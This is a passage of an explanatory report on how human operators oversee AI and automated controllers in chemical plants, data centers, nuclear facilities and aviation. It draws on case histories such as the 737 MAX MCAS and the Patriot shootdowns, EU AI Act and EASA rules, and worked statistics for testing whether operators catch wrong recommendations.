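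The phone calls also show that some operators wanted permission before overriding the controller, even though they had a way to stop it and the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns remained active whatever it did. There was time for a call on a column where valves needed attention every quarter of an hour. At the reactor, the operator has two minutes, so an override that people hesitate to use without asking is practically useless.

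### What a clean record is worth

Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control and caused no problems in almost a year of testing. According to Sakura, it has now run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model. These claims come from a vendor and a satisfied customer, but operators would probably notice if their plant made bad product for years.

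A record without failures has a limited meaning, which a simple rule makes clear. If a system runs for n days without failing, and the days are alike and independent, then with 95% confidence:

daily failure rate < 3/n

After 35 days, the true rate could be as high as one failure every 12 days. After four years, the upper limit falls to about one every 16 months. That is low enough to let the controller run a column that has other protection, but too high to justify removing the protection, because a plant can't accept a serious accident every 16 months.

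The rule also assumes that the controller stays the same, which is unclear from Yokogawa's two accounts. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa listed as a benefit that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. In the later customer story, it said that a new, more stable version went into operation in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both accounts may be true if the old version would have worked but the engineers had a better one. Either way, the 35 days belong to an earlier version, and operators who base their trust on that record need to know when a new version takes over and the record starts again.

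Some staff seem to trust the controller more than any record can justify. One put its reliability at 100%. The same person added that the plant could go straight back to the current version if a new one failed, which is a much better reason for confidence.

### Cooling Google's data centers

In 2016, Google's AI company DeepMind and its data center staff built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators checked and carried out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But they found that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the operators themselves asked whether automation could achieve the savings without the manual work.

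The later system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the energy use that different settings would produce, and sends the best permitted ones to the data center. It discards settings whose predictions have low confidence. Operators define the safety limits, and a local control system checks every instruction against its own limits. If the AI breaks a limit, the local system takes over smoothly. Operators can also switch to the ordinary rules at any time. Google began with a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. The reported energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months.

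These operators were willing to hand over authority without having every action justified. They wanted to stop evaluating the actions, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on reading 1,000 explanations. They had also seen and carried out the recommendations for up to two years, and they kept the power to set the boundaries. An operator who understands the boundaries can predict the worst the controller could do, even without being able to predict its next action.

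Cooling problems are less dangerous than a runaway reaction, and a company writing about its own product has little reason to dwell on poor results. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides a fairer comparison, from trials of an algorithm similar to the data center one at a university and at a commercial complex with shops and apartments. In one method, the AI and the building's usual controller ran on alternate days so that both faced similar weather. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

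Many learned controllers, including the water-tank controller, discount future costs. Luo and colleagues instead had theirs predict energy use over a fixed period ahead, partly because facility managers find that easier to understand. A manager who knows how many hours ahead the system predicts can tell which of its decisions to question. The same explanation applies to every action and stays true until an engineer changes the setting.

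### Controllers that copy the operator

Gaining trust through experience is slow, and some companies shortcut it by training controllers to behave as operators expect. Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe controllers that their company, Liveline Technologies, has run in car-parts factories since 2023. The software trains several candidates for each product and installs the one with the highest score:

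score = 0.3 × reward + 0.2 × process stability − 0.5 × |departure from operators' settings|

Gu and colleagues call the last term the operator-trust term, and it carries half of the total weight. In an invented example, one candidate scores 0.8 for both reward and stability and departs from the operators' settings by 0.1, for a total of 0.24 + 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.35. A second candidate scores a perfect 1.0 on both but departs by 0.5, for a total of 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.25 = 0.25. The software would install the first candidate, although the second controls the process better.

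When the company dropped the term for six months at one factory, operators overrode 23% of the installed controllers, even though they had passed every test of accuracy and stability. The figure is rough, since only 15 controllers took part and no whole number of them makes 23% (three would be 20% and four 27%). Gu and colleagues also don't report how many controllers the operators overrode with the term in place, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

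The finding is still believable, and engineers elsewhere expect the same problem. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) discuss a learned controller for a research factory's heating network. They warn that even a controller that performs well may lose operators' acceptance if its patterns differ from the familiar rules, and that explaining individual actions doesn't fully address this.

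Penalizing unfamiliar behavior makes operators more willing to accept a controller, but "trust" is too strong a word for that. The penalty measures how far the controller departs from operators' habits, so if they have run a machine badly for years, it favors a controller that does the same. ENEOS instead put a controller with surprising moves into service, which led to several nervous phone calls. Its operators now learn from those moves, which a controller trained to imitate them could hardly have taught them.

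Like the other sites, Liveline's factories run a conventional controller in parallel, which takes over if the learned one is unavailable, produces a setting outside its range or is overridden. Gu and colleagues report no safety incidents from the learned controllers. With this backup, an operator who distrusts the AI for a bad reason makes the factory somewhat less efficient, and one who trusts it too much still has a fallback.

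### Outside the reactor

The US nuclear industry adopted AI quickly in 2026, but mainly for paperwork. In August, Atomic Canyon and industry groups made an assistant called NIVA available across the country's fleet. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), it helps plant staff navigate huge collections of documents. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that companies including Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, had tried it for six months. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes *IEEE Spectrum* as saying that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI and most had accepted.

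Searching documents is far less risky than moving control rods. A wrong search result can mislead an engineer, but the engineer can read the document and see whether it answers the question. Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, said in The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) that there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now".

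Researchers are working on automated reactor control. *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy that aims, among other things, to automate reactor control with AI at national laboratories. In September, engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically, which *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) describes as a first for the United States. Automatic control doesn't require a learned model, so the test is stronger evidence about remote operation than about AI. There is no record yet of operators supervising a learned controller on a commercial nuclear reactor.

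### A function the pilots didn't know about

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the best-known case of people losing control to automation they didn't understand. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wing. This made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing wanted the new model to handle like the old ones, partly because retraining pilots is expensive, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. It acted during manual flight when a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

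The aircraft carried two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 report that a replacement sensor on the Lion Air jet was wrong by 21 degrees. MCAS therefore kept pushing the nose down, and the captain kept pulling it back up, more than 20 times. A cockpit warning should also have shown that the two sensors disagreed, but it wasn't working on that aircraft.

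The pilots had never heard of MCAS. Skraaning and colleagues describe how Boeing, with the regulator's approval, left it out of the flight manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. Boeing had considered a light to show that MCAS had failed, but later made this part of a warning for a related system. The company's meeting notes recorded a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more demanding certification and training.

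It is unclear from the official reports whether an explanation would have saved both aircraft. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew, who also didn't know about MCAS, flew the same jet with the same faulty sensor. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer and landed safely. Their written report left out what they had done, so the next crew didn't know what had worked.

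Before the Ethiopian flight, Boeing and the US regulator had sent airlines instructions on what to do if the nose kept dropping. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report shows that the crew did switch off the stabilizer's motor. But the first officer then couldn't move the stabilizer by hand, probably because the aircraft's high speed had put heavy loads on it. Somebody restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

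Survival thus did not depend only on having an explanation, since one crew survived without one and another died after receiving at least part of one. Knowing about MCAS would very likely have helped the first Lion Air captain recognize the problem sooner, and Boeing had no good reason to withhold that information. But recovery also depended on a fallback that worked at the aircraft's speed.

MCAS was conventional software with fixed rules that its designers could read, and one sentence would have told pilots what it did. The case shows the danger of hiding a function that can act against the person in charge, which applies to learned controllers as well. It can't show that people need explanations of learned models, or that they could use them. It does show that a faithful explanation can omit what an operator needs to know. A message such as "Nose down because the angle is too steep" would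 have matched the software exactly without telling the pilots that the other sensor disagreed. The drifting thermometer at the reactor poses the same problem.

Skraaning and colleagues call the MCAS case cautionary but say it does not rule out automation that stays in the background. They suggest that MCAS might have been safe without being visible if it had compared readings from several sensors and if maintenance and cockpit design had been better.

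### Operators trained to trust the screen

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and the second was a US Navy F/A-18. Both of the Tornado's crew members and the F/A-18's pilot died.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the Tornado shootdown. The Patriot battery's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the crew. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired.

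The inquiry found that Patriot crews had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused more on generic threats than on false alarms. The classification rules were also too broad for the conditions in Iraq. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course.

A US Defense Science Board task force reached a similar view in 2005. It described a largely automatic operating procedure, with operators trained to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks the system was designed for, but this war involved about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine ballistic-missile attacks. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low rate of misclassification will produce dangerous false alarms. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with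 changes to the software, displays and training.

The Patriot crew relied on their system and the ENEOS operators were nervous about theirs, but both groups' trust was shaped by their organizations. The army taught its crews to believe the screen, and the plant gave its operators six months to form a view. More trust would not have made the Patriot crew safer, and a persuasive reason for the classification could have made things worse. "Descending fast toward the battery" was accurate, but it also describes an aircraft coming in to land. The crew needed evidence that the aircraft might be friendly, such as a friendly flight path in the area, but the battery had poor links to the wider air-defense network that might have supplied it.

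Like MCAS, the Patriot used conventional software, so the case is about how people treat a classification, not how a learned model makes one. If anything, that makes it more relevant to AI, because the crew could have relied on a neural network in the same way.

### Why nobody explains a skid

Drivers trust electronic stability control in the sense that they drive with it every day, though most couldn't say what it does. The system uses sensors to compare where the driver is steering with how the car is turning. If the car starts to spin or slide wide, the system brakes individual wheels, and often cuts engine power, to correct it before the driver could read an explanation.

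The evidence for electronic stability control comes from crash data on millions of vehicles. In 2007, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration made the system compulsory for new cars and light trucks, with full effect from the 2012 model year. It estimated then that the system prevented about a third of single-vehicle crashes in cars and more than half in sport utility vehicles. A single butadiene column, such as the one at Yokkaichi, couldn't provide that kind of evidence about rare accidents even over decades of operation.

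A system's design matters as much as its record. Stability control helps the car go where the driver is already steering, so the driver rarely has reason to resist it. It acts briefly, and when it detects its own fault it can switch off, leaving a car that drives like an older model without the system. MCAS also had a narrow task, but a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly while the pilots tried to counteract it, and switching it off left them with a manual trim wheel that they might not be able to turn.

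The US rule on stability control requires a warning light to alert drivers when the system has failed, which is the one fact about it that should change how they drive. The light doesn't explain how the system works or why it braked a particular wheel.

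## Approval for use: rules, safety arguments and acceptance tests

Checking that operators understand an AI control system well enough to supervise it is much harder than checking that a car has a working warning light for stability control. None of the main European, nuclear or cybersecurity texts on the subject sets a measurable standard for that understanding. A company that relies on operators to catch the system's mistakes therefore has to produce its own evidence that they can.

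### Binding duties under the EU AI Act

Most requirements in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. In critical infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system (usually the supplier) to make it transparent enough for the deployer (the organization using it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain its output.

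Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system, which in a control room means the operators. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable them to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
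- bring it to a safe stop

Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these articles requires a reason for every output. A provider could plausibly comply by offering good training on the system's limits and displaying the readings behind each action. Article 86 of the Act does create a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only for people affected by them, and it excludes critical infrastructure. Providers must also declare how accurate the system is, though they don't have to declare how often operators notice its errors.

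These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, moved the starting date for critical infrastructure from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. The amendment didn't change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish standards on how providers can comply. Those standards could eventually supply the missing measure of understanding.

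Older systems may be exempt from these duties. The Act will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private grid company that installs a controller in November 2027 might never have to comply with Article 14. It is less clear whether retraining such a controller would count as a significant design change, since retraining can greatly change its behavior without changing anything an operator would recognize as its design.

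Providers and deployers must already take measures to support the "AI literacy" of their staff, but under the amended Article 4 they don't have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

### When a controller counts as a safety component

Chemical plants aren't on the Act's list of critical infrastructure. The reactor's controller could still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment that needs an outside assessment. That depends largely on the definition of a safety component, which the European Union narrowed in July.

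A system used only to optimize performance, with no safety role, doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The reactor's controller would therefore count if a wrong setting could cause a runaway reaction, even if the supplier described it as a way to save cooling water.

The supplier would have a better argument if a separate system shut the reactor down before anyone could be hurt. A regulator could reply that shutdown systems sometimes fail, and that the Act sets no probability above which a possible failure "endangers" people. If the supplier won, a well-engineered shutdown system would have removed the legal duty to help operators understand the controller. That may be a reasonable outcome, but it should rest on an analysis of the hazard rather than on a convenient description.

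### EASA's ten objectives

The Act's articles on information and oversight apply to aviation only indirectly. The authorities that write aviation rules must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

EASA's 2024 concept paper has ten objectives for operational explainability. Applicants should first decide which outputs need an explanation. They should make each explanation clear and valid, with timing and detail that suit the task, and let users ask for more. Training should prepare users for alerts that the system has left its intended operating conditions or that its confidence has dropped. Users also need information about unsafe conditions early enough to act.

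The objective on relevance is the closest to a test. It calls for explanations that let users "assess the appropriateness of the decision / action". However, the suggested way to meet it repeats the objective and then lists what an explanation might include, such as the system's goal, its data sources and the trade-offs it made. An applicant could provide everything on the list without learning whether the explanations lead controllers to reject more bad advice.

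Under EASA's guidance, the simplest aids need no explanations beyond what existing display rules require. The agency also sees no need for or benefit from real-time explanations in time-critical situations, where users have to rely on what they learned in training. EASA calls this "latent explainability". By that standard, a reactor operator with two minutes to act should have received most of the explanation in training.

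The concept paper is guidance, but it can become more binding in a particular project. In *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for certification, EASA asked the applicant to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective in an earlier issue of the paper. EASA is still developing general rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the different areas of aviation.

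In September 2026, EASA told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested asking applicants whether the role expected of the human is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. That is the right question, but applicants can't answer it convincingly without testing people.

### Advice for nuclear plants and industrial control

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) is a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK (ONR) and the US (NRC). In a disclaimer, they tell readers not to treat it as requirements or guidance, but it still gives a good idea of what the regulators will ask.

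The regulators classify AI systems by how much autonomy they have and how serious a failure would be. When a failure could significantly affect safety but people can verify the output before acting on it, the regulators want a robust verification process. When people can't verify it within a reasonable time, either the AI has to work properly or more robust systems have to limit the damage. Whether a plant can rely on its operators to catch errors therefore depends first on how much time they have to check the output.

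One of the paper's examples is an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions in the control room. No standard specifically covers such a system. The regulators would expect the plant to identify the existing standards for control rooms and safety software, find the gaps that AI creates, and add protection where needed. That protection could be another AI technique or a conventional system that existing standards fully cover.

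Skraaning and colleagues describe P7001, a project of the engineering association IEEE to define "measurable, testable levels of transparency" for groups such as users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. Such levels would help a buyer compare products, but they measure what a system can show people and don't test whether its operators notice it.

In December 2025, government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, the guidance has four principles: understand AI's risks, consider carefully where to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in safeguards such as human oversight and transparency. The guidance advises owners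 but creates no legal duties.

CISA mentions the risk that process models drift over time. Drift can make an operator's experience a misleading basis for trust. For example, an operator who watched a controller handle two hundred feed changes correctly may be relying on a record from before the heat exchangers became fouled.

### Safety cases that count on the operator

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. For the reactor, it might begin with the claim that wrong valve settings will cause a runaway less than once in 10,000 years. The argument could be that the controller is seldom wrong, operators catch many of its errors, and a separate shutdown system deals with most of the rest. Each part needs its own evidence, such as test results, simulator trials and maintenance records.

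If a safety argument relies on operators to catch the AI's errors, the operators are a safety barrier that can fail, as a relief valve can. The argument needs evidence that operators notice wrong outputs in time and have a response that works, not only that the screen shows them explanations. This evidence has to cover the conditions in which the argument relies on them, even if that means a tired operator at 03:10 with thirty alarms on the screen.

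A reviewer would also look for ways the barriers could fail together, because two barriers that share a fault may provide little more protection than one. If the controller, the explanation and the operator's main display all use the same thermometer, one drifting sensor can cause the controller to make a mistake and also hide it from the operator who is supposed to catch it.

The people who approve the system need to understand the argument too. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check this for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. They worry that a good safety case no longer proves that its authors understand the system, because pressure to release products reduces scrutiny and AI tools can write documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them.

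The method has two parts. The team justifies its understanding of the case in an "Understanding Basis". It checks that the argument is coherent, rests on evidence and agrees with outside sources, and that its simplifications are true enough for the decision. The decision-maker then makes a "Personal Understanding Statement" about the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and how the decision was framed. For each, the decision-maker should be able to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. The statement also lists what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether that matters.

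Before signing a safety case, a plant manager might have to predict how it would be affected if the controller and the shutdown system shared a thermometer. A manager who can't answer shouldn't sign, even if the document is well written.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that working through the method improved the decision, the system and the safety argument. They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but haven't yet run them on anyone, so it isn't known whether people who pass would make better decisions. The method is aimed at people who approve systems, whereas operators would need shorter tests under time pressure.

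### Ten errors a year

The value of operators' understanding to a safety case is easy to calculate if their catch rate is known. Suppose that a system makes 1,000 safety-relevant recommendations a year and 1% are wrong:

errors that pass = recommendations × share wrong × (1 − share caught)

| Share of errors caught | Errors that pass in a year | Chance of a year in which none pass |
|---|---|---|
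| 40% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 60% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 13.5% |

If operators catch 60% of the ten errors without explanations, they miss four. Explanations that raise the catch rate to 80% would reduce the misses to two, but explanations that reassure operators and lower the rate to 40% would increase them to six. A safety case therefore can't rest on the assumption that explanations help.

Engineers could get the same benefit by improving the model. If only 0.5% of recommendations were wrong and operators still caught 60% of the errors, two errors would pass in every 1,000 recommendations, as with the better explanations. But operators who see fewer errors may check less, so their catch rate might fall below 60%.

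The calculation treats all errors alike, which could make the operators look better than they are. They will probably catch the obvious errors. The four they miss may have the most convincing explanations, and may also do the most damage. The safety case therefore needs a catch rate for each important type of error as well as an average.

### What 29 trials can show

Engineers in the process industries commonly assume that an operator will respond correctly to about 90% of clear alarms, given a written procedure and enough time. No alarm sounds when an AI system makes a wrong recommendation, so a company that wants to claim its operators will catch 90% of these errors should have to demonstrate it.

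If operators really caught only 90% of errors, the chance that they would catch *n* in a row is 0.9ⁿ. For 28 trials this is 5.2%, and for 29 it is 4.7%. A run of 29 catches without a miss therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the catch rate is at least 90%. Other targets need different numbers of trials:

| Catch rate to demonstrate | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
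|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The test is hard to pass. Operators who caught 95% of errors would complete 29 trials without a miss only 23% of the time. A plant will be tempted to keep testing until operators miss nothing, so it should set the number of trials and permitted misses beforehand.

The trials must also be independent, and repeated trials with a few operators aren't. Suppose that five operators each face the same kind of fault six times and catch it every time. That looks like 30 successes. But if each operator either knows how to spot this fault or doesn't, the plant has really learned five things, and five successes demonstrate a catch rate of only 55%. In less extreme cases, statisticians use an approximate correction:

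effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number per operator, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.3, the 30 trials are equivalent to about 12 independent ones, which would demonstrate 78%. A test without misses can't be used to estimate ρ, because everyone's results are the same.

An acceptance test has to show that operators catch a high enough share of wrong recommendations. The simplest approach is to give 29 operators one wrong recommendation each. A plant with 20 operators would need to recruit more from similar sites. Comparing two displays takes fewer people, because each operator can try both and differences between operators largely cancel out.

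### Designing a test that operators can fail

The wrong recommendations in an acceptance test should come with the explanations the system would really give. If a thermometer has drifted and wrongly reads 90 degrees, the explanation on the screen should be that the valve opened because the tank is at 90 degrees. Testers who write a vague or clumsy explanation for each error would be giving operators a clue that they won't get on shift.

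The faults should also vary, and could include a drifting sensor, an unfamiliar feed, a failed pump and a bad software update. If all 29 operators see the same drifting thermometer, the result applies only to drifting thermometers. An average across different faults is useful only if the mix resembles what happens in the plant.

To keep errors unexpected, the plant might make only one recommendation in 20 wrong. Each of the 29 operators would then judge 20 recommendations, for a total of 580. Some of the correct recommendations should look surprising. An operator who rejected everything would catch every error, so the plant must also limit how many correct recommendations operators reject. It should count an error caught after the decision deadline as a miss.

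The US nuclear regulator's guidance for reviewing control rooms already calls for similar tests, in which operating crews try the complete design in a simulator against performance criteria set in advance. A plant could add wrong AI recommendations to these trials and repeat them after a major change to the model. Waiting for evidence from normal service would be slower and less safe. At ten errors a year, collecting 29 would take about three years, and errors that got past the operators might go unnoticed.

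The European research project AI4REALNET has gone further than most in planning such evaluations. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* describes its protocols for power grids, railways and air traffic control, with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. Software "perturbation agents" simulate cyberattacks and failures, and the researchers measure how well the system recovers. They also measure operators' trust, workload and experience with the tools.

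The simulated failures are especially useful because they could produce wrong recommendations without endangering a real grid. But the 62 indicators are not enough to decide whether to accept a system. CORDIS reports no minimum share of wrong recommendations that operators must catch, and a regulator would need that figure even if the scores for trust and workload were good.

### Limits, shutdowns and restricted use

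Engineers can also make a plant's safety depend less on operators understanding the controller. The simplest way is to limit what the controller can do. At the reactor, engineers might let the controller move the valve by no more than five percentage points a minute. Going from 40% to 65% would then take five minutes, and after two minutes the valve would be at only 50%. An operator who suspected the thermometer was wrong would have more time to check it.

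The same limit would slow the controller during a real runaway reaction, so the plant would then need another source of rapid cooling. Fixed limits also can't stop a setting that is within the permitted range but wrong for the current conditions. Engineers need to understand the process very well to choose the limits, so this approach shifts some of the need for understanding from the operator to the engineers.

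An independent shutdown system is often a stronger safeguard. Suppose, pessimistically, that every error that operators miss would cause a runaway unless the shutdown system worked. The average number of runaways per year is then the number of errors that pass multiplied by the probability that the shutdown fails. The table again starts with ten errors a year:

| Share caught by operators | Shutdown failures | Limits on the valve | Average time between runaways |
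|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 in 100 | None | 25 years |
| 80% | 1 in 100 | None | 50 years |
| 60% | 1 in 1,000 | None | 250 years |
| 60% | 1 in 1,000 | Only 1 in 50 errors can cause a runaway | 12,500 years |
| 40% | 1 in 1,000 | Only 1 in 50 errors can cause a runaway | 8,300 years |
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 | Only 1 in 50 errors can cause a runaway | 5,000 years |

With these invented numbers, the limits and the shutdown system provide most of the protection. Whether the plant meets its target of one runaway in 10,000 years still depends on its operators. It meets the target if they catch 60% of errors but not if they catch 40%, so explanations that reassure them into missing more errors could make the safety case fail.

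An improvement to the shutdown system is also easier to prove than an improvement in the operators' catch rate. Making the system ten times more reliable has the same effect as raising the catch rate from 60% to 96%. To demonstrate 96%, a plant would need 74 independent trials in which the operators missed nothing. Independent trials are hard to arrange because operators remember earlier tests, but engineers can test a shutdown valve as often as they like without that problem.

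These figures assume that the safeguards fail independently. A shutdown system that relies on the controller's thermometer could fail at the same time as the controller. CNSC, ONR and NRC therefore recommend several independent layers of defense. They also suggest using the simplest possible technology alongside AI, because engineers can analyze how simple technology fails.

A good shutdown system doesn't make a bad controller acceptable. In another of the regulators' examples, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a nuclear plant's turbine. The turbine then has more unnecessary trips, which trip the reactor and place extra demands on its protection system, and that system could fail on any of them.

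Some processes also cannot be made safe by switching things off. A chemical reactor can often be stopped, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and disconnecting an overloaded power line can overload others. In such cases, it may be better to check a recommendation independently before anyone acts on it. EASA says that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organization may not need formal qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its outputs. TenneT similarly recalculates grid plans in its operators' usual simulator.

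A plant can also restrict the conditions in which it uses the AI. Suppose half of the ten yearly errors occur in the hours after a change of feed. If the plant switched the controller off during those hours, five errors would remain, and operators who caught 60% of them would miss two. Operators would miss the same number if the plant left the controller on and raised the catch rate to 80%, but the restriction works without any explanation of the AI's outputs.

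This works only if the plant can reliably detect that conditions have changed. It also returns control of the valve to operators in the difficult hours, perhaps after weeks of barely touching it. They would need to know what the controller had been doing, what to do next, and, through regular practice, how to run the reactor by hand. The plant should also test the handover in the simulator, including cases where the alert comes late.
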